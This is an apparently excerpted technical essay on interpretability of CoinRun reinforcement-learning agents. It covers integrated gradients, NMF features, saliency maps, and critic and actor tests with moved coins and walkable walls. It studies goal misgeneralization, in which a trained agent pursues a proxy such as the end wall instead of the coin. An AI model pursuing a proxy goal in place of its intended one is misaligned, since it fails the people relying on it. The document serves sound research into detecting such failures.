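Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed and Hilton and colleagues used, takes the gradient all the way up from zero. Consider the activations αA(x), with α going from 0 to 1, so that the whole layer fades in at once. By the chain rule, the value estimate changes along this line at the rate

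d/dα F(αA(x)) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) · ∂F/∂aᵢ(αA(x)),

with one term for each activation i. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

V(x) − F(0) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αA(x)) dα.

The attribution to activation i is the i-th term of the sum on the right. The attributions add up exactly to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the estimate for this frame and the estimate the later layers would produce if every activation in layer 2b were zero. In the small example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages one half, and multiplying by x = 2 gives the full attribution of 1.

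Each attribution is the activation multiplied by the value estimate's average sensitivity to it along the line. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) found that the coin's attribution fell on moved-coin levels, which could reflect a weaker activation or a lower sensitivity. An activation of zero always gets an attribution of zero, so the method cannot credit the absence of a feature. A frame may warrant a high value estimate because it has no buzzsaws, but the buzzsaw feature will get none of the credit.

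Attribution methods can also divide credit differently when cues interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, because it limits the result. Another well-founded method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, and acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between features. If a critic raised its estimate only when it detected both a coin and a wall, the split between the two would depend partly on the method.

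### The ten steps and the baseline

A computer has to replace the integral with a sum. Hilton and colleagues evaluated the gradient at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and averaged the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the right difference and using more steps if they don't.

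Ten steps is therefore rather few. In the small example above, only four of the ten points lie on the slope (the fifth falls on the corner, where software typically treats the function as flat), so the method returns 0.8 instead of 1. A hundred steps would give 0.98. The error in the 2020 network is probably smaller, because its many corners lie at different points along the line and the errors partly cancel. Hilton and colleagues also chose a type of pooling that makes the gradients change more smoothly. Still, small differences between attributions may come from this error.

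The meaning of the attributions also depends on the starting point, or baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole output. The silent layer contains no signal, but Hilton and colleagues found that its output, F(0), was of the same order as the average value estimate. Their attributions therefore explain how the estimate for a frame differs from a roughly typical one. If F(0) were 0.90 and the estimate for a frame were 0.95, the positive and negative attributions would sum to 0.05. Hilton and colleagues accordingly describe positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news.

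For networks that classify photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. This would be a strange choice in the original CoinRun, because black velocity squares mean that the character is running left and falling, both at full speed. Setting all of layer 2b's activations to zero has no such meaning, but no frame of the game produces that state. Nor does any frame produce most of the states on the line between zero and the real activations, where all the activations are scaled down by the same factor. The attributions therefore depend partly on how the later layers handle states that never occurred in training.

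### Choosing features by their effect

NMF applied to activations finds what a layer responds to. Hilton and colleagues found it more useful to apply NMF to the attributions. They filled the same kind of table as before with attributions to the value estimate. Some of these are negative, which NMF does not allow, so they separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. A row (0.02, −0.03) becomes two rows, (0.02, 0) and (0, 0.03).

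When NMF is limited to a few directions, it minimizes the squared error by using them for the columns with the largest numbers. A channel that responds strongly to platform edges has large numbers in a table of activations, even if the critic doesn't use it. In that case its attributions are close to zero, so giving it a direction when factoring a table of attributions would barely reduce the error.

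When Hilton and colleagues asked for only four directions, they got these:

- buzzsaw
- coin
- enemy moving left
- agent or enemy moving right

Coins, buzzsaws and enemies all end the episode when the character touches them. By comparison, the first four of the sixteen activation-based directions responded to walls, the end of a platform, and a mixture of the velocity squares and the edge of the screen.

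The coin's place among the four is evidence that it affected the critic's value estimate, since a strong response alone would not have put it there. However, the frames again came from ordinary levels, and a feature could affect the estimate less, or more, in other kinds of levels.

### Coins, hazards and two false sightings

On ordinary levels, the attributions mostly had the expected signs, positive for coins and negative for buzzsaws and enemies. They were also very concentrated. In one hand-picked frame, ten of the roughly 4,000 position-channel pairs (about 1,000 positions times four NMF channels) accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. This total ignores signs, so it can be much larger than the net effect on the value estimate. The concentration fits Hilton and colleagues' idea that the network relies on small visual shortcuts.

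They also used the attributions to study why the agent occasionally lost. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The network has no memory, so it had no information about the hidden buzzsaw. The character drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it.

In the two most informative cases, the network detected something that was not there. Hilton and colleagues found these cases by looking for steps with an unusually high or low advantage, the measure of surprise used in training. In the first, the network mistook the yellow-brown background shape beside a wall for a coin. The value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, and they used attribution to trace the jump to the coin feature. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step, mostly because the buzzsaw feature responded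 to the character, a grey-blue figure crouching in front of a mottled background, although the frame also contained a real buzzsaw.

The sizes of these jumps make sense if the estimate is a discounted chance of success. For an agent certain to succeed, 95% corresponds to a coin about 50 steps away and 98% to one about 20 steps away. The false coin therefore had the same effect on the estimate as bringing the end of the level about 30 steps closer, and the false buzzsaw had the same effect as adding a roughly 10% risk of death.

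These errors are better evidence than a real coin at the end of a level, where the rest of the frame also indicates success. The estimate rose when something looked like a coin, even though the level had not become easier. But the shape was beside a wall, as real coins are in training, so the error doesn't show whether the same shape in the middle of a level would also have raised the estimate. Hilton and colleagues report that both errors were too brief to affect how the agent played.

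### Two cues that always appear together

Some attributions had the wrong sign. In the hand-picked frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. In frames with extreme value estimates, such as the one with the false buzzsaw, most features had large attributions of both signs, and a substantial part of the attribution belonged to none of the NMF directions. Langosco and colleagues had similar trouble with signs in their pixel maps for the 2022 agent, and relied on magnitudes alone.

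Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that the wrong signs come from cues that are correlated in training. Their example is the end of the level, where a coin and a long wall appear together. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when they come into view. The network could add 1% for each, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

We can extend the example to moved coins. Let c be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and define w the same way for the end wall. The table compares the two splits with a third critic, which multiplies the cues and so responds only when both are present.

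| | c + w | 3c − w | 2cw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the estimate, coin beside end wall | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution in that frame: coin, wall | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Rise in the estimate, coin alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Rise in the estimate, end wall alone | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the coin and end wall always appear together in training, the three critics predict the same values on every training level, so their training errors are also the same. Their predictions differ once the coin is moved. The second critic would give the highest estimate of the three for a coin in the middle of a level, and would lower its estimate at an end wall without a coin.

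Training would not favour one split over the other. For a critic that adds up the two cues, the error depends only on the sum of the two weights, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and their random starting values determine the split. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 2 and −2, they end at 3 and −1. A real network is more complicated, because it learns its features at the same time and the coin and the wall don't enter the picture at exactly the same moment. The few frames that show only one of them could push the weights towards a particular split, but probably only weakly.

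Attribution distinguishes the first two critics, which measuring their forecasts on training levels could not do. But it does not distinguish the first from the third, although a coin on its own raises one estimate by 1 and the other not at all. This is because attribution is calculated along a straight line from zero, on which the coin and the wall increase together, so the calculation never includes a state with a strong coin and no wall. A coin at the end of an ordinary level can therefore receive positive attribution even if the critic gives no credit to a coin anywhere else.

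Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) observed this kind of arbitrariness in trained agents. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze with a black background. A yellow pixel combines red and green, so an agent could detect the line through either colour channel. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference, although their training differed only in the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold for a network retrained with a new seed.

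The CoinRun agents behaved less arbitrarily, since all ten of Langosco and colleagues' training runs produced agents that ignored the coin. Some cues are evidently easier to learn than others. But Hilton and colleagues' attributions describe a single network, and another training run could have produced one with a different split of attribution between the coin and the wall.

### Predicting success and choosing actions

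Even a perfect attribution of the value estimate would explain only what the critic uses to predict success, and the critic does not select the agent's actions. At the end of an ordinary level, running right is the best move whether or not the network detects the coin, so the coin can raise the value estimate without changing the action.

An agent may pursue things that lower its value estimate. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's inventory between early and late stages of the game. In 89.1% of the pairs they tested, the fuller late-game inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both stages, apparently because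 a full inventory means that few rewards remain. Tools would therefore often receive negative attribution, yet the agent reliably makes them. The reward for making a tool compensates for the fall in the value estimate, so training still reinforces the action. Similarly, touching the coin in CoinRun brings the reward and reduces all future reward to zero.

Integrated gradients can also be applied to the actor. To explain why the agent jumped instead of walking, one could attribute the difference between the actor's scores for the two moves to the network's activations. Hilton and colleagues note that the method works for any output of the network but concentrate on the value estimate. Attributing the actor's scores would bear more directly on what the agent pursues. Correlated cues would still be a problem, because on ordinary levels the coin and the end wall are both reasons to go right.

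### Heat maps of five CoinRun agents

Many studies of game-playing agents use saliency maps, which colour the parts of the image that most affect an output. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied two saliency methods to five CoinRun agents. Some agents learned only from the game's reward, and others also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable situations.

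Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by its average gradient, sums the channels, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can produce different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

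Pandev made maps at five points during training. The maps of one agent with a curiosity bonus gradually focused on "platform edges, collectibles", while those of a standard agent remained scattered. The highlighted area covered 37.6% of the image for the first agent and 28.1% for the second. Pandev concludes that curiosity leads agents to attend to more of their surroundings.

The agents are a poor basis for conclusions about CoinRun in general. They trained on ten levels for one million steps, 1/200 as many as the 2022 agent. The network that Hilton and colleagues trained on 100 levels relied mainly on irrelevant background objects, and training on ten levels does even less to make an agent learn what a coin is.

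The maps also could not show whether an agent relies on the coin or the end wall. The coin, CoinRun's only collectible, was always beside the wall, so a coarse patch of colour there could mark either. A sharper map would not solve the problem. For the first and third critics in the table, Grad-CAM would highlight both cues, even though these two critics behave differently when the coin moves. For the second, Grad-CAM would probably highlight only the coin, because it discards negative values, and this would hide the wall's effect. The coverage figures don't help, because they measure only the size of the highlighted area.

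Pandev at least compared several agents at several stages of training. According to the literature review in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make saliency maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

### From a heat map to an explanation

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) makes the general case against this practice. It collects 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

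Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. Saliency maps seem to confirm this because they highlight the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the maps did not highlight the new tunnel in the same way. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, although an agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general should have responded to all of them.

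Their second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. They froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The maps hardly changed, but the agent's performance fell by different amounts, most when the numbers were out of order. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, but showed almost nothing about how. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish explanations.

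People also seem to be bad at inferring goals from such maps. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents with four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its play. With saliency maps, they were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With videos of the agent's behaviour in similar situations, they were right 53.0% of the time. The participants were not specialists, so experts might do better. But for each goal, the most popular answer with saliency maps was wrong, which suggests that the maps misled people.

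Hilton and colleagues' attributions are less exposed to these objections than a typical heat map because they refer to labelled features instead of patches of colour, and because Hilton and colleagues tested two of the hazard features by editing the network's weights. They did not test the coin feature this way, so the coin's correlation with the end wall remains a problem. Atrey and colleagues' remedy of changing the game and observing the output applies directly here.

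Naderi and colleagues did this for the critic of their Crafter agent. A diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe, so they made four versions of each state that differed only in whether the diamond and the pickaxe were present. They excluded states in which the agent could have made the pickaxe. The critic's estimate was highest for the version with both in 95.61% of cases. A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward would also have raised its estimate for a diamond the agent could not collect.

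The same design would distinguish the three critics in the table. It directly compares the value estimates for four versions of a CoinRun frame: one with both the coin and the end wall, one with only the coin, one with only the end wall, and one with neither. It therefore needs neither a baseline nor a path from zero. Ordinary levels almost never provide the versions with only the coin or only the end wall.

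## What happened to the coin feature when the coin was moved

Hilton and colleagues took all their frames from ordinary levels, so they never saw how the coin feature behaves when the coin is away from the end wall. In 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey applied the same tools to the 2020 network on moved-coin levels. Koch (as jbkjr) and Langosco reported the results in a post. The coin generally lost its positive attribution, but the team considered its results on the features inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, the 2020 study's lead author, had helped the team with the tools and replied to the post with several reasons to be careful.

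The team wanted to know why an agent with a coin feature runs past coins. One possibility was that a coin in any position raises the critic's value estimate but doesn't affect the actor's choice of action. The other was that a coin in an unfamiliar position affects neither output.

### The 2021 re-analysis

The team started with attribution to the value estimate. jbkjr and Langosco write that on moved-coin levels the coin is "generally no longer attributed any positive value". They illustrate this with an example frame and give no count, so we don't know how often it happened. It is also unclear whether the coin's attribution was zero or negative, which would mean different things about the critic.

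They then repeated the search for feature directions with frames from moved-coin levels. A single feature in the 2020 set had examples full of coins, while several in the new set did, and some of these mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive" because the network seems to be sensitive to the coin, but it isn't clear how. They added that coin detection at least appears to depend on context, since none of the new features seemed to pick out coins regardless of their surroundings.

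The team also followed the value estimate through one episode on a moved-coin level. The post describes a small rise in response to the coin as plausible but not certain. The estimate rose far more when the character was about to reach the end wall. jbkjr and Langosco consider this the clearer result, and suggest that both the critic and the actor have learned to favour the proxy over the coin.

The value estimate usually has more room to rise in the middle of a level than near the end, where it is already high and a coin or a wall can't add much. Suppose the estimate is 0.80 when a moved coin comes into view 20 steps away. If the critic valued the coin as it did in training, the estimate should jump to about 0.98. A weak response to the coin and a strong one to the wall is therefore the opposite of what we'd expect from a critic that had learned to value coins wherever they are.

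Still, this was one episode. A commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the team had tried the same thing with more episodes, but no one replied under the post. The end of a level also has no more hazards ahead, which would raise the critic's estimate even if the wall had no effect on it.

Rohin Shah posted a more confident summary in the comments, stating that the interpretability tools showed the end wall matters much more than the coin to both the actor and the critic. The post partly supports this for the value function. It presents no attributions for the actor's output, so its evidence about the actor comes from watching the agent play.

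Hilton agreed with the team about the agent's behaviour, and wrote that it was undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He objected only to what the team had inferred from the network's internals.

### The test levels came from another version of the game

The 2020 network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the team built its moved-coin levels from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. Hilton pointed out that this made the frames more unfamiliar to the network than the team may have realised. The loss of attribution could therefore have come from a change other than moving the coin.

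Each activation in layer 2b depends on a 24 by 24 pixel window, so removing the squares changes only the activations near the top left corner and can't directly weaken the layer's response to a coin in the middle of the screen. But the later layers combine information from the whole frame, and the critic may weight a coin differently without the squares that show the character's speed. The version mismatch is therefore a bigger problem for the attribution result than for the claim that the network still detects coins.

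The lack of a velocity square in the Procgen version may also have affected which features the team found. Hilton and colleagues had shown that the coin feature responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the character is running right at full speed. The agent spends much of its time doing this, whereas a coin is on the screen only briefly. Some of the activity that made the coin channel stand out in 2020 may have come from the square, and this activity would disappear in the Procgen version even if the coin stayed where it was.

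To separate the two changes, one would need to measure the coin's attribution under four conditions:

| | Coin at the end wall | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, with velocity squares | usually positive (2020) | not reported |
| Procgen version, without the squares | not reported | generally not positive (2021) |

One study used original levels with the coin at the end, and the other used Procgen levels with the coin moved, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the coin's position from that of the game version. If the attribution stayed positive on Procgen levels with the coin at the end, the missing squares alone could not explain why it disappeared. If it also disappeared on original levels with the coin moved, moving the coin would be enough to explain the loss.

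Hilton noted that the 2020 study's supplementary material includes networks and interfaces for both versions of the game, so one could also repeat the analysis on a network trained on Procgen levels, for which the absence of the squares would be normal.

### The feature directions changed, but the network did not

The team ran the published network without retraining it, so its 32 channels in layer 2b used the same filters on moved-coin levels as on ordinary ones. The coin feature therefore can't have split into several features inside the network. NMF produced a different summary because it was given different frames.

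Hilton also pointed out that the team had used moved-coin levels both to choose the most important directions and to calculate the attributions. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and using the moved-coin levels only to calculate the attributions. The old coin direction might still receive some attribution, but too little for NMF to select it.

A modest decline could be enough to remove a feature from the selection. NMF minimizes squared error, so if a channel's attributions shrink to a third of their former size, leaving the channel out adds only a ninth as much error as before. If the other channels' attributions stay the same, NMF may assign the direction to one of them instead. The coin feature would then be missing from the list even though it still had a third of its earlier effect.

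The mix of frames probably changed too, because an agent that misses a moved coin can spend hundreds of steps jumping at the end wall. Unless the team removed these frames, they would make up a large part of the sample, and more of the NMF directions would represent whatever is visible at the wall.

So the new set of features is weak evidence about whether the coin detector still works. adamShimi similarly objected that finding different features in a different environment doesn't invalidate the ones from 2020. But the result does show that the 2020 features are not a fixed list of what the layer detects, and that someone who had seen only the moved-coin levels might not have found a clean coin feature.

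Keeping the 2020 directions fixed would settle this point. The coin direction is close to a single channel, so one could read that channel's activations and attributions on moved-coin levels without running NMF again. The "residual" feature in Hilton and colleagues' interface, which shows the attribution that none of the selected directions accounts for, would also be worth checking. If NMF no longer selects the coin channel, some of the coin's attribution may be in that residual.

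### Coins in the strongest examples

Hilton also said that coins may appear in most of the strongest examples of several new features even if those features put only a small weight on coins. He thought something similar had happened with the "buzzsaw or platform" feature in 2020.

Suppose a direction has a weight of 1 on a buzzsaw channel and 0.1 on the coin channel, and both channels reach an activation of 3 when their object is present. A buzzsaw alone scores 3, a coin alone scores 0.3, and a buzzsaw beside a coin scores 3.3. If the sample contains enough buzzsaws beside coins, the strongest examples will all show both. A person might then conclude that the feature detects coins near buzzsaws, though it is a buzzsaw feature with a slight response to coins.

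Coins appear alongside other objects more often in levels where the coin has been moved. A moved coin can be next to a buzzsaw, on a platform or above ground of any colour. The example patches will therefore show coins in more varied surroundings, even if the features respond to exactly the same things as before.

This weakens the post's suggestion that the network detects coins differently depending on context. Several features have coins in their examples, which may be because the network has several coin detectors, each for a different setting, or because it has one coin channel that contributes a little to several of the new directions.

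The weights of the new directions would show which is closer to the truth. Each direction has only 32 weights, including one on the old coin channel. One could also compare each feature's responses to a coin alone, a buzzsaw alone and both together, or look at examples from its whole range of responses instead of just the strongest. The same checks would be useful for the original coin feature, since its label also depends on the strongest examples.

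### A detector that responds less or matters less

Hilton also points out that the coin feature's attribution is its activation multiplied by the value estimate's average sensitivity to it, so a fall in either could have caused the loss of attribution.

Hilton described the two cases as a change in the "bottom" of the network, up to layer 2b, and a change in the "top", which turns that layer's activations into a value estimate. In the first case, the network partly fails to detect a coin in an unusual place, while in the second, it detects the coin as well as before but the critic gives the detection less weight. He thought the truth was probably a mixture, and that it would be interesting to check.

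A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so if the 24 by 24 window around a moved coin contained the same pixels as a window at the end of an ordinary level, layer 2b would respond in the same way, apart from small effects of how the pooling grid lines up. Distance from the end of the level can't affect this layer's response to a coin. The response can fall only if the coin's immediate surroundings differ, most obviously the wall.

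Such an effect is possible, since the shape that the network misidentified as a coin in 2020 was also next to a wall. The network's top layers can respond in more varied ways because they take in more of the image.

The most direct test is to record the coin channel's activation at the coin's position, both on levels where the coin is in its usual place and on levels where it has been moved. A similar activation with a much lower attribution would suggest that the change occurs at the top of the network. A much lower activation would show that the detector depends on the coin's surroundings, and placing a moved coin beside an ordinary wall could then test whether the response recovers.

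A lower activation would not entirely rule out a change in how the later layers respond to the coin. The average sensitivity is calculated as all the activations grow from zero to their values in the frame, so it can depend on the strength of the coin's activation. To separate the effects, one could copy the coin channel's activation from an ordinary frame to the coin's position in a moved-coin frame and rerun the later layers. If the value estimate rose to the level a coin normally produces, the weak detector would have been the main problem. If it barely moved, the critic would be insensitive to even a full-strength coin signal.

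### How an intact detector can lose all its attribution

A small example shows that the coin's attribution can disappear without any change in the detector. The function and the numbers are an illustration, not measurements from the network. Let c be the activation of a coin detector and w that of an end-wall detector, each equal to 1 when its object is in view and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the value estimate is

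F = max(0, c + w − 1).

F is 1 when both objects are in view and 0 when only one is. To calculate the attributions for a frame with both, let the two activations grow together from 0 to 1, so that c = w = α. Then

F = max(0, 2α − 1).

When α is below 0.5, F is 0 and both gradients are 0. Above 0.5, F is c + w − 1, so both gradients are 1. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over the line, and multiplying by an activation of 1 gives the coin and the wall an attribution of 0.5 each. The attributions add up to 1, which equals the change in F from the start of the line to the end.

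Now take away the wall. Only the coin's activation grows, so

F = max(0, α − 1).

This value and the gradient are both 0 for every α from 0 to 1, so the coin's attribution is 0 even though the detector's activation is still 1.

| Frame | Coin activation | Wall activation | F | Attribution to coin | Attribution to wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
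| Coin alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End wall alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero is correct because, in this example, a coin without a wall doesn't raise the value estimate. But a zero here doesn't show that the network has stopped detecting the coin.

A network can produce the same attributions when the fault is in its coin detector instead of its critic. Suppose the critic averages the two signals, F = (c + w)/2, but the detector responds to a coin only when there is a wall beside it. With both objects in view, the coin and the wall again get 0.5 each. With the coin alone, c is 0, so the coin's attribution is also 0. This critic would assign value to a coin anywhere if the detector responded to it, whereas the critic in the table ignores a correct detection. The coin's attribution falls from 0.5 to 0 in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the coin's activation.

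Setting the detector's output c to 0 wouldn't distinguish the two networks either. In the frame with the coin alone, the value estimate would stay at 0 in both, because the later layers of one don't use the signal and the other has no signal to remove.

The critic in the table is too simple to explain everything the team observed. It gives an end wall without a coin a value of 0, but in the traced episode the estimate rose sharply near the end wall, presumably after the coin had gone out of view. A critic that combines both ideas would fit better:

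F = w/2 + max(0, c + w − 1)/2

The wall alone now raises the estimate to 0.5, and adding the coin raises it to 1, but the coin alone still has no effect. The coin's attribution is 0.25 beside the wall and 0 elsewhere. The averaging critic with the wall-dependent detector also gives 0.5 for the wall alone, so the traced episode doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. It is evidence against the idea that the critic raises its estimate only when both objects are present.

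If the coin detector had worked normally and the critic had added a fixed amount for every coin, the coin would have kept its positive attribution wherever it was. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong for the frames where the attribution disappeared, unless the missing velocity squares or the newly selected directions caused the change.

### Whether anyone ran the checks

No one who wrote the 2021 post replied to Hilton in its comments, and no later study appears to have repeated the analysis of the 2020 network with his corrections. The closest follow-up is in the 2022 version of the paper by Koch and colleagues, which uses a different method on their own agent.

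Koch and colleagues calculated how the value estimate would respond to a small change in each pixel, averaged the result over the three colour channels and blurred it into a map. The agent had been trained on Procgen levels, so the velocity squares were no longer a problem. The maps also needed no NMF directions, so none had to be chosen on new levels. On both ordinary and moved-coin levels, the end wall stood out strongly, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. They conclude from the maps only that the end wall appears more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

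This makes it less likely that the critic relied on the wall only because of the version mismatch, but it doesn't answer Hilton's question about the detector. A pixel's gradient depends on both how the early layers respond to it and how later layers use that response, so a faint coin could again mean that either had changed. The team also divided each map by its own largest value, so the brightness of coins can't be compared across frames. A wall with a very large gradient makes the coin in the same frame look fainter even if the coin's own gradient hasn't changed.

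The paper also compares the critic's average estimates with and without a coin, which doesn't require identifying any features. This comparison can show whether a visible coin changes the critic's output, but not whether a coin detector in the middle of the network still works.

Neel Nanda asked whether someone could build on the 2020 techniques to predict the misgeneralization in CoinRun. The question appeared in *200 COP in MI*, part of a series of open problems in mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a network performs) that began in December 2022. Predicting the misgeneralization is harder than explaining it afterwards, because one would have to find the warning signs in the network before moving the coin. Nanda also recommended comparing pairs of inputs that are mostly alike but lead to importantly different actions, which controls for much of the network's irrelevant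 behaviour.

*RL interpretability*, a public table for tracking work on these problems, lists no project for the CoinRun question, although it has an April 2023 entry for another problem. This is only weak evidence that nobody tried, since researchers didn't have to register their work there. The basic measurements would not require training a new agent, because Hilton and colleagues released the network's weights and the code for calculating attributions.

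## Which cue the critic follows and which the actor follows

The 2021 re-analysis left it unclear how the critic responds to a coin away from the end wall. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tested their own agent more directly, without using feature directions. They compared the critic's value estimates with and without a coin in view, then ran the agent on levels with an end wall it could walk through. They concluded that neither output follows the coin, since the critic's estimate depends on the end wall and the actor moves right.

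They wanted to find out which part of the agent fails. The actor might be doing what a mistaken critic trained it to do, or the critic might have correctly learned the value of coins and the actor failed to follow it. They think both parts fail, in different ways.

### Four cues that coincide in training

On an ordinary level, the agent could be heading for the coin, for the tall wall beside it, for the far-right end of the level as a place, or simply in the direction right. All four would produce the same run. They make different predictions once someone moves the coin or changes the wall:

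| What the agent follows | Coin moved to the middle of the level | End wall the character can walk through |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | goes to the coin, turning back if it has overshot | goes to the coin and ignores the wall |
| The end wall | runs past the coin and stays at the wall | stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| The far-right location | runs past the coin and stays at the end | stops where the level normally ends, or goes on to the new end |
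| The direction right | runs past the coin and pushes against the wall | walks through and keeps going |

Moving the coin separates only the first row from the other three.

Some of the four cues are easier for the network to use than others. The coin and the wall are objects in the image, but the network would have to infer the far-right location from landmarks, the most obvious of which is the end wall. Each image is centred on the character and the agent has no memory, so a single frame doesn't directly show how far the character has come.

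The direction "right" isn't in the image either, but the actor doesn't need it to be. It can give rightward moves a high probability in every frame except when it has to deal with an obstacle.

The critic outputs one number per frame, and in training the correct number rises as the character gets closer to the coin. Unlike the actor, the critic therefore has to rely on something in the image that changes as the end of the level gets closer. This alone is a reason to expect the two outputs to rely on different cues.

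### The value estimate with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues sorted 950 images by the stage of the level they came from: the beginning, the middle, the end, and after the end (presumably beyond a wall the character had passed through). Each stage included images with and without a coin in view, making eight groups. They averaged the critic's output in each group and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, recalculating the average on many random resamples of the images.

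The average was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

A high estimate at the end of an ordinary level is reasonable because the reward is close. Images that show only one cue, the coin or the wall, are more informative. When an agent is at the end of a moved-coin level with no coin in view, it has probably missed the coin and will earn nothing, yet the critic's estimate is high. When an agent is in the middle of a level with a coin in view, it may be a few steps from the reward, yet the estimate is about the same as without the coin. This pattern fits a critic that uses only the wall well. It does not fit any of the three ways of dividing credit between coin and wall considered earlier, because in each of them the coin affects the estimate.

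An accurate critic would raise its estimate when a coin is a short way ahead, even if the agent ignores coins. The critic predicts how well this particular agent will do, and agents that ignore the coin still run into it often. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested collected 59% of moved coins, so a coin a short way ahead means a fair chance of an early reward.

The effect could be nonzero even though it wasn't significant. Langosco and colleagues don't say whether 950 is the total number of images or the number in each group. If it is the total, each group has about 119 images. If the estimates within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.025, compared with 0.009 with 950 images per group. In the 2020 network, the background shape that the network mistook for a coin raised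 the estimate by 0.03. A test with the smaller groups could easily miss an effect of that size.

Langosco and colleagues also don't describe how they chose the images. If the images with and without a coin came from different frames, the frames may have differed in other ways, such as the number of hazards ahead. Running the same frame with and without the coin erased would avoid this problem and reveal much smaller effects. But the difference between the end of the level and the rest of it is large, and a small effect of the coin would not change the conclusion that the critic mostly relies on something else.

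### What the pixel maps add

These averages show where in a level the estimate is high, but not which part of the image makes it high. At the end of a level, the cause could be the wall or the absence of further hazards. To narrow this down, Langosco and colleagues mapped pixel gradients, and the end wall stood out on both ordinary and moved-coin levels. They caution that the maps alone show only that the wall appears to matter more than the coin.

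Two steps in the method could distort the coin's apparent importance. Averaging each pixel's gradient over the three colours could make the coin look less important than it is. The coin is yellow, so it has a lot of red and green and little blue. A network that detects it by its colour might have gradients of 1 for red, 1 for green and −2 for blue, which average to zero. When the network detects an object by its brightness, the gradients have the same sign in all three colours, so they don't cancel. Blurring the map over 5 by 5 pixels can make the coin look more important than it is, because on ordinary levels the coin is beside the wall and some of the wall's large gradient spreads onto it.

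A gradient also measures the effect of slightly changing a pixel, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the whole object. The 950-image comparison is therefore better evidence about the coin, and the maps are mainly useful as a hint that the wall is what raises the estimate at the end.

Even if the wall raises the critic's value estimate, the critic could be responding to any tall wall or using the wall to identify the place where the reward usually comes. Langosco and colleagues describe the critic's proxy both as the wall and as a location, and their experiments don't separate the two. Placing a similar wall in the middle of a level would be a useful test, because the estimate should rise there only if the critic responds to the wall regardless of its surroundings.

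### A wall the agent can walk through

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent heading for "a tall, left-facing wall" would behave the same way on moved-coin levels as one that moves right. To tell the two apart, they changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. They reasoned that an actor consistent with the critic should stay at the wall or return to it after passing through.

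The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept moving right. The true rate of stopping is therefore probably below 3%, at least for this agent.

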